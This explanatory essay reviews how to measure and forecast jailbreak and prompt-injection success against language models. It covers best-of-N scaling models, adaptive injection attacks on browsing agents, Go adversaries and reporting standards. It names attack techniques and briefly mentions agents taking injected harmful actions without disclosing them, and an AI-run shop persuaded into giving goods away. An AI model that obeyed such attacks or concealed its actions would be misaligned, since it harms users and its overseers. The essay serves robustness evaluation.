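An attacker who wants one particular answer can keep trying variations of the same request. How quickly the success rate rises then depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own fixed success probability θ, drawn from a *Beta distribution*. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The density at θ is proportional to

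θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

and the average is α ÷ (α + β).

Each failed attempt is evidence that a request is hard to break. Since an attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, a failure multiplies the density by 1 − θ, which gives another Beta distribution with β increased by 1. Among requests that have resisted j attempts, the next attempt therefore fails with an average probability of (β + j) ÷ (α + β + j). Multiplying these probabilities together gives the share that resists all N attempts:

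β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The attack success rate at N is 1 minus this product. When N is large, the product is close to a constant times N^(−α). This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). A smaller α means more of the requests are nearly unbreakable, so the success rate rises more slowly.

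The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of the paper's simulations.

| Attempts | Success rate in the Beta model | If all requests were equally easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% |

Feng and colleagues tested the forecasting model on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. They made 100 attempts at each request and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000. To reduce the effect of a poor fit, they started from the measured rate at 100 attempts and used the forecasting model only to predict the increase after that.

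Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, the simpler method treats the request as unbreakable, so it tends to predict too few successes. For example, one attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation eventually succeeded on 92.6% of the requests to GPT-4.1 mini. The Beta model predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. On a single attempt, this attack did worse than a language model trained to write jailbreaks, but by the 15th attempt it was ahead.

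In the model, every request can eventually be broken, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. The model also has only two parameters, which may be too few. A Beta distribution that matches Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 at one and 100 attempts gives a success rate of about 28% within ten attempts, but Gray Swan measured 33.6%.

### Does success follow a power law?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that no fixed power law describes these attacks. The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The longest runs made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts. Each attempt added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

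If a power law held, the exponent would settle at a constant value, but in one model it rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the unbroken prompts still unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, but only 1% at an exponent of 2.

Biroli explains the rise by modeling the prompts' success probabilities as roughly log-normal. This distribution contains fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution, so after many attempts, attacks succeed on the remaining prompts faster than a power law predicts. A defender who relied on the power law would tend to overestimate how many prompts stay safe.

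Both models were then fitted to the results of up to 100 attempts and tested on up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the log-normal version's estimate of the share of prompts still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by a factor of 1.7 for one and nearly 2 for the other. The main automated judge was unreliable; in a human check, only 14% of the replies it flagged were harmful. But the log-normal version also predicted better with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, so its advantage does not depend on the main judge.

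Other researchers had reported that the share of unbroken prompts follows a power law at first, then falls much faster, at an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this change to the small number of prompts in the tests. After enough attempts, only the hardest prompt still has a realistic chance of staying unbroken, and any single prompt's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially. With more prompts, the exponential fall starts later.

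Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten and Biroli by a factor of 100, so the new results don't contradict the accuracy that Feng and colleagues reported. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice of curve matters more for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

### An attacker who changes the queries

All of these forecasts extrapolate from one known source of queries. Feng and colleagues note that their fitted numbers may change if the set of requests changes. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study attackers who adapt. Biroli excludes attacks that use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

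A small change in the queries can spoil a forecast. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request with no hostile intent can change its chance of producing harm by orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries, if the deployment is large enough.

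An attacker can also send a rare query many times. In the invented example above, a query that works 1.7% of the time turns up once in 100,000. An attacker who finds it can send it 100 times and has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a forecast that is exactly right for ordinary users could therefore be of little use for predicting this attacker's success.

Testers can search for such queries themselves, but a search doesn't show how often the queries occur in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a method that searches for severe failures while estimating their probability under a stated distribution of prompts. This estimate, too, applies only to that distribution.

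Forecasts can still help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the better option was ahead by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time. They also suggest updating forecasts as real queries arrive, which would add new kinds of attack to the data, but only after someone had started using them.

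## What the cases share, and which metrics expose the failures

An attacker who finds a rare query that causes a failure can keep sending it. The nine cases differ in whether an opponent can repeat a failure this way and in how much damage one failure does.

Ordinary tests can miss a weak situation for two reasons. It may be *rare*, meaning that it depends on chance and nobody can cause it at will, or *unvisited*, meaning that it is easy to reach but ordinary opponents have no reason to go there. In Go, large loops in danger of capture were unvisited. Wu estimated that they arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, but the adversary won nearly every game by creating one. GPT-5's single zero in ComtradeBench, the data-collection test with injected faults, may have been rare in the sense above, because randomness in the model's replies could have caused it.

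| Case | Weak situation | Can an opponent steer there? | Is one error fatal? | Can the attack be repeated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022 | Unvisited | Yes, in nearly every game | Yes, once the loop cannot escape | Yes |
| Repaired Go programs | Unvisited versions of the loop | Yes, after new training | Yes | Yes, until the next repair |
| Language models at chess | Common for most models | Nobody has tried | Depends on the opponent | Unknown |
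| Poker programs | Common, affecting many hands | Needs little steering | No, the losses add up | Yes |
| Long tasks | A few hard steps | Yes, by setting the task | Only if the agent cannot recover | Yes, where the same step always fails |
| Injected faults | Common for GPT-4o on one task | Yes, by choosing that task | No, another request would fix it | About half the time |
| AI-run shop | Unvisited by ordinary customers | Yes, by persuasion | Nearly, since free prices affect every later sale | Yes, with new stories |
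| Prompt injection | Unvisited, and found in only some scenarios | Yes, by writing what the agent reads | Yes, if nobody can undo the action | At least half the time for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Forecasts of harmful replies | Rare among sampled queries | Yes, after finding the query | Yes, if one harmful answer is enough | Yes, at that query's own success rate |

The two Go cases most clearly show good steps with reliable losses. In the game that Pelrine analysed, one of KataGo's 149 moves accounted for its whole loss, and the adversary won 97% of games at the same level of difficulty or higher. The repaired programs lost less reliably. At 65,536 visits, new adversaries won 42% of games against the KataGo from the nine rounds of training, 56% against the May 2024 KataGo and 78% against the vision transformer.

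Prompt injection partly fits the pattern of good average steps and lost outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the public competition, yet attacks that had beaten it once worked again at least half the time. But nobody broke 24 of the 37 scenarios, so an attacker targeting one of those had no reliable method. The shop looks similar because Claudius held out for a long time and then gave everything away, though nobody graded its individual replies and each version ran only once.

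The poker programs Slumbot and Act1 made frequent errors because they played whole groups of different hands in the same way. They still finished near the top of their competition, although a prepared opponent could have won more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands from either.

Some failures in the long tasks and the fault tests were reliable, but no opponent caused them. GPT-5.2 with voting failed every 255-move puzzle because of a few hard steps, and all of GPT-4o's zeros in the 30-run test came from repeating one bad page request. Anyone who could choose the task could exploit either weakness. Most of the language models' chess losses reflect generally weak play, because the models make several mistakes a game. The forecasting studies measured the chance of a harmful reply and had no opponent, so they are examples of adversaries exploiting rare errors only if an attacker resends the worst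 query.

Whether a weakness is common, rare or unvisited determines which tests will find it. Almost any test that grades the work properly will find a common one. More runs under the same conditions will eventually turn up a rare one. More runs rarely help with an unvisited one, so testers have to search for it, as the Go researchers did by training an adversary.

### What each metric averages over

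Suppose a system fails with probability f(x) in situation x, and that situation makes up a share w(x) of a test. The average failure rate is then

the sum over all situations of w(x) × f(x)

An adversary who can choose the situation gets the largest f(x) within reach. The average can be far below this maximum if the test gives the worst situations little weight. CVaR, the mean over the worst runs, gives bad results more weight, but it can use only results that the test contains. If w(x) is zero, the test has no results from situation x, so no calculation on the test data can reveal a failure there.

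| Metric | What it averages over | What it misses | Where it would have given warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean step score | All moves or actions in the test | Which move decided the result, and situations outside the test | Ordinary weakness at chess, but none of the attacks |
| Blunder rate | All moves, counting only large errors | Whether an opponent can cause the blunder | Weaker language models at chess |
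| Win rate or Elo | Games against a mix of opponents | Opponents who have prepared for this system | Dota 2, if listed separately for each team |
| pass^k | Tasks, after k runs of each | The severity of a failure, and an opponent's choice of task | GPT-4o on τ-bench, with about 61% in one run and 25% in all of eight |
| Worst case over seeds | Nothing, since it is the lowest score found | Seeds that nobody ran, and how often the low score occurs | GPT-4o's zeros in ComtradeBench |
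| CVaR | The worst stated fraction of runs | Disasters much rarer than that fraction | GPT-4o in ComtradeBench, with 0.320 against a mean of 0.805 |
| Attack success rate at k | Scenarios, after k attempts at each | Which scenarios fail every time, and attacks nobody tried | Claude Opus 4.5, with 4.7% for one attempt and 63.0% within 100 |
| Lower bound on exploitability | Games against one opponent who searches for weaknesses | Better adversaries | KataGo and the poker program Slumbot |
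| Attacker's cost | Nothing, since it is the cost of the cheapest successful attack found | Cheaper attacks that nobody has found | The repaired Go programs |

An ordinary win rate against an opponent trained to beat the system gives a lower bound on exploitability. The opponent has to train against the current version, because the repaired programs that Tseng and colleagues tested resisted older adversaries but still lost to new ones.

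Step scores can still sometimes reveal a weakness before any outcome goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the task succeeds. A measure of whether the agent followed its rules would detect the shortcut, which someone who guessed a booking reference could later exploit.

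### Two systems with the same average

System A succeeds 95% of the time on every task, and its runs are independent. System B always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%. Both succeed in 95% of runs overall, but A scores better on some other metrics and B scores better on others.

| Measure | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean success rate | 95% | 95% |
| CVaR over the worst 20% of single runs | 0.75 | 0.75 |
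| pass^8 | 66% | 95% |
| Outcome consistency, as defined by Rabanser and colleagues | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Attack success rate at 20, averaged over tasks | 64% | 5% |
| Success rate on the worst task | 95% | 0% |
| Adversary chooses the task and tries once | Wins 5% | Wins 100% |
| Adversary chooses the task and tries 20 times | Wins at least once, 64% | Wins every time |

For A, pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. For B, it is 95%, because B passes all eight runs on the tasks it can do and none on the others. The attack success rate at 20 also makes B look much safer. With twenty attempts at each task, an attacker will beat A on 64% of tasks, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, but will beat B only on the 5% it can never do. Both metrics average over all tasks, but an adversary who knows B's weakness will try only the tasks B always fails.

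An adversary who doesn't know B's weakness must search for it. If the adversary picks a task at random for each attempt, both systems fail 5% of the time, and the first success takes 20 attempts on average. The adversary then knows a task on which B always fails, but has learned nothing useful about A. Repeating that task 100 times would succeed about five times against A and 100 times against B. If a single success is enough, as with a leaked secret, the two systems are equally risky against this adversary. If each success adds to the loss, as with improper refunds, B soon becomes about 20 times as costly as A.

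*Success in every try* measures this second danger better. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if all k attempts work, which is the attacker's counterpart of pass^k. With three attempts, the average success rate by this measure is 0.0125% for A and 5% for B.

B has an advantage if its owner finds the weakness first. Rabanser and colleagues call fixed failures "far more manageable" than unpredictable ones, because a developer can debug those tasks or stop the agent from attempting them. Blocking 5% of tasks would make B perfect on the rest, while blocking tasks would not help A. But B's fixed failures are just as useful to an attacker who finds them first.

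Running each task once doesn't distinguish the two systems, because either would fail about 50 times in 1,000 tasks. Rerunning the 50 failed tasks once would produce two or three more failures for A and 50 for B. This test needs few extra runs, and the organisers of the prompt injection competition did something similar when they reran successful attacks.

Real systems can lie between A and B, and changing their settings can move them from one towards the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent harmful requests to two Llama 2 models while varying how randomly the models chose their words. The success rate for one reply stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. The failures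 had spread across more requests, moving from B's pattern towards A's.

### What an adequate report contains

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, what the attacker requests and what the attacker can do. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its probability accurately. They draw an analogy to medicine, where nobody should judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

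The adversaries that beat Slumbot and KataGo could query their victims directly, but Pelrine beat a customised KataGo online without such access. If a report omits what access the adversary had, readers can't judge whether a real attacker could do the same.

Attack success rates depend on the number of tries. One jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The new method produced 392 replies to each request and used an automated scorer to select one, while the rival produced only one. With a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

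A report should also include the success rate of plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each, with the sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different graders, so the difference between their scores is uncertain, but repetition alone seems to account for much of that method's success.

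**The adversary's effort.** The number of tries does not fully measure the effort behind an attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna, a small language model. One puts the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites it. When rewriting could run five separate searches of up to five rounds and the story got one reply, rewriting scored 64% and the story 32%. When rewriting had a single search of five rounds and the story got five replies, the story scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Both the number of replies and the structure of the search changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that the ranking of attacks can depend on how testers allocate effort.

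Effort can also vary greatly between people in the same test. Dziemian and colleagues report that the 50 most active of their 464 participants accounted for about 88% each of the conversations, submissions and successful attacks. If these were largely the same people on all three measures, they succeeded about as often per submission as everyone else, and persistence mattered more than skill. A test with 464 casual participants could have produced far fewer successes.

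**Whether the adversary adapted**
*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents with prompt injections, most of them collected from real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When a program revised failed injections in response to the agent's actions, the success rate within 64 attempts was between 30.66% and 95.41%.

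That increase combines adaptation with extra attempts. If each injection attempt had a 4% chance of succeeding on every task, 64 independent attempts without adaptation would succeed at least once 93% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so plain repetition would probably do worse. Evaluators can measure its effect by repeating the original injections 64 times and reporting that result beside the adaptive one.

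An attack may have many settings, and testers can report the average success rate across them, the success rate of the best one, or the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports all three for an attack in which one language model rewrites requests to another. On Mistral-7B, the average over nine settings was 39.7%, the best setting reached 69%, and the three prompt templates together succeeded on 88% of requests. For a second attack, which teaches the model a code and then sends requests in it, the corresponding figures over 36 settings were 16%, 81% and 100%.

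The three templates individually broke a reported 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one template worked on 88%. Maple and colleagues argue that different templates work on different requests, so the best one alone understates the danger. But the gain could also come from extra tries, since three templates give the attacker three times as many as one. If the templates had succeeded independently at their reported rates, together they would have broken 93% of requests. The combined figure is still useful for assessing the danger from an attacker who can try all three.

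The worst result over a set of seeds also depends on how many seeds were tried, so a report should include that number and whether anyone chose the seeds after seeing the results. It should also count failed searches. Three of the Go adversaries made their victims look robust until a later adversary beat all of those victims.

Grader errors can matter more than sample size. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A program that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave the attack a 96.0% success rate, while a language-model grader gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

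A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail 50% of the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader's errors are mostly missed failures on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, the measured failure rates can be 46% and 60%. Developers therefore need to check the grader separately on each system and each kind of attack.

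A confidence interval also has to use the right unit of observation. All the successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 occurred in 13 scenarios, so the thousands of attempts are not thousands of independent observations. The table below gives a report for that competition and for the attack on KataGo.

| What to state | Loop attack on KataGo | Competition against Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
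| Definition of success | The adversary wins the game | The agent takes the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, does not mention it |
| Access | The network's output for any position, but not its weights | One piece of what the agent reads, with a view of the whole conversation |
| Effort | 2,223 days on one V100 processor | 464 people over three weeks, divided among 13 models |
| Tries | 1,000 games at 4,096 visits | About 12,000 attempts |
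| Adaptation | Trained against KataGo | People could revise a draft after seeing the agent's response |
| Source of the worst result | The adversary at the end of its training | Every scenario that somebody broke |
| Result, with a rough 95% interval | 97.3% of games (96–98%) | 35% of scenarios (22–51%) |

Neither interval covers attacks that nobody tried. The KataGo interval applies only to this adversary at this setting, and another training run might produce a stronger or weaker adversary. The competition interval is calculated as if the 37 scenarios were a random sample of possible jobs, although the organisers designed them.

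Some tests will lack part of this information. In their benchmark audits, Zhang and colleagues mark each check as passed, failed or not probed, so a check that nobody ran never counts as a pass. This is a good convention, and a developer who has not tested an adaptive attack could likewise report it as not probed.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection is that this kind of testing has no natural end, because any imperfect system will lose to a good enough adversary, and more searching can only make its worst result worse. Exploitability can also give very different systems the same score. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns.

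The result also depends on the attacker's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared language models as attackers and found that their average success correlated most strongly with their scores on social-science questions, and less strongly with their scores on science and mathematics. The paper suggests that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, although a correlation can't establish this. Replacing the attacker could therefore change a system's score even if the system stayed the same.

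Stating the adversary's limits answers much of the objection. The claim is then only about whether a particular adversary, with known access and a fixed amount of effort, beat the system, and another team can check it. Stating the limits also distinguishes the two chess programs, because only one of them takes any effort to beat.

Measuring success at a single number of tries may not be enough, because rankings can change as that number grows, as they did in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. A curve of success against the number of tries would show such a change.

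Attackers given the same number of tries can still differ in skill and methods, and the three GPT-5.6 models ranked in opposite orders against two sets of attacks. Within one study, testers can solve this problem by using the same attacker on every system. Across studies, they can include a system that others have already tested. Anthropic and OpenAI did this by chance when both published results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one team's attacker does much better against the shared system, readers know not to compare the two teams' other scores directly.

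Budgets also go out of date. Practice chess games against Gemini 4 Carbon cost a small fraction of what they did against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that was too expensive for most people when testers set the budget may soon be cheap, so a report should give its date and the amount of work the attack took, as well as the price.

Even with a good budget, a worst-case result does not predict how often people will attack. A shop whose customers never try to trick it may lose little money despite a serious weakness. Its owner needs the ordinary average to plan for those customers and a separate estimate of how many attackers to expect. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance of working without failure under specified conditions, which an adversary changes.

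Some decisions can be made without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, since one example proves the behaviour is possible. Wu could start adding loops to KataGo's training once he had seen the attack, whether it won 97% of games or 72%.
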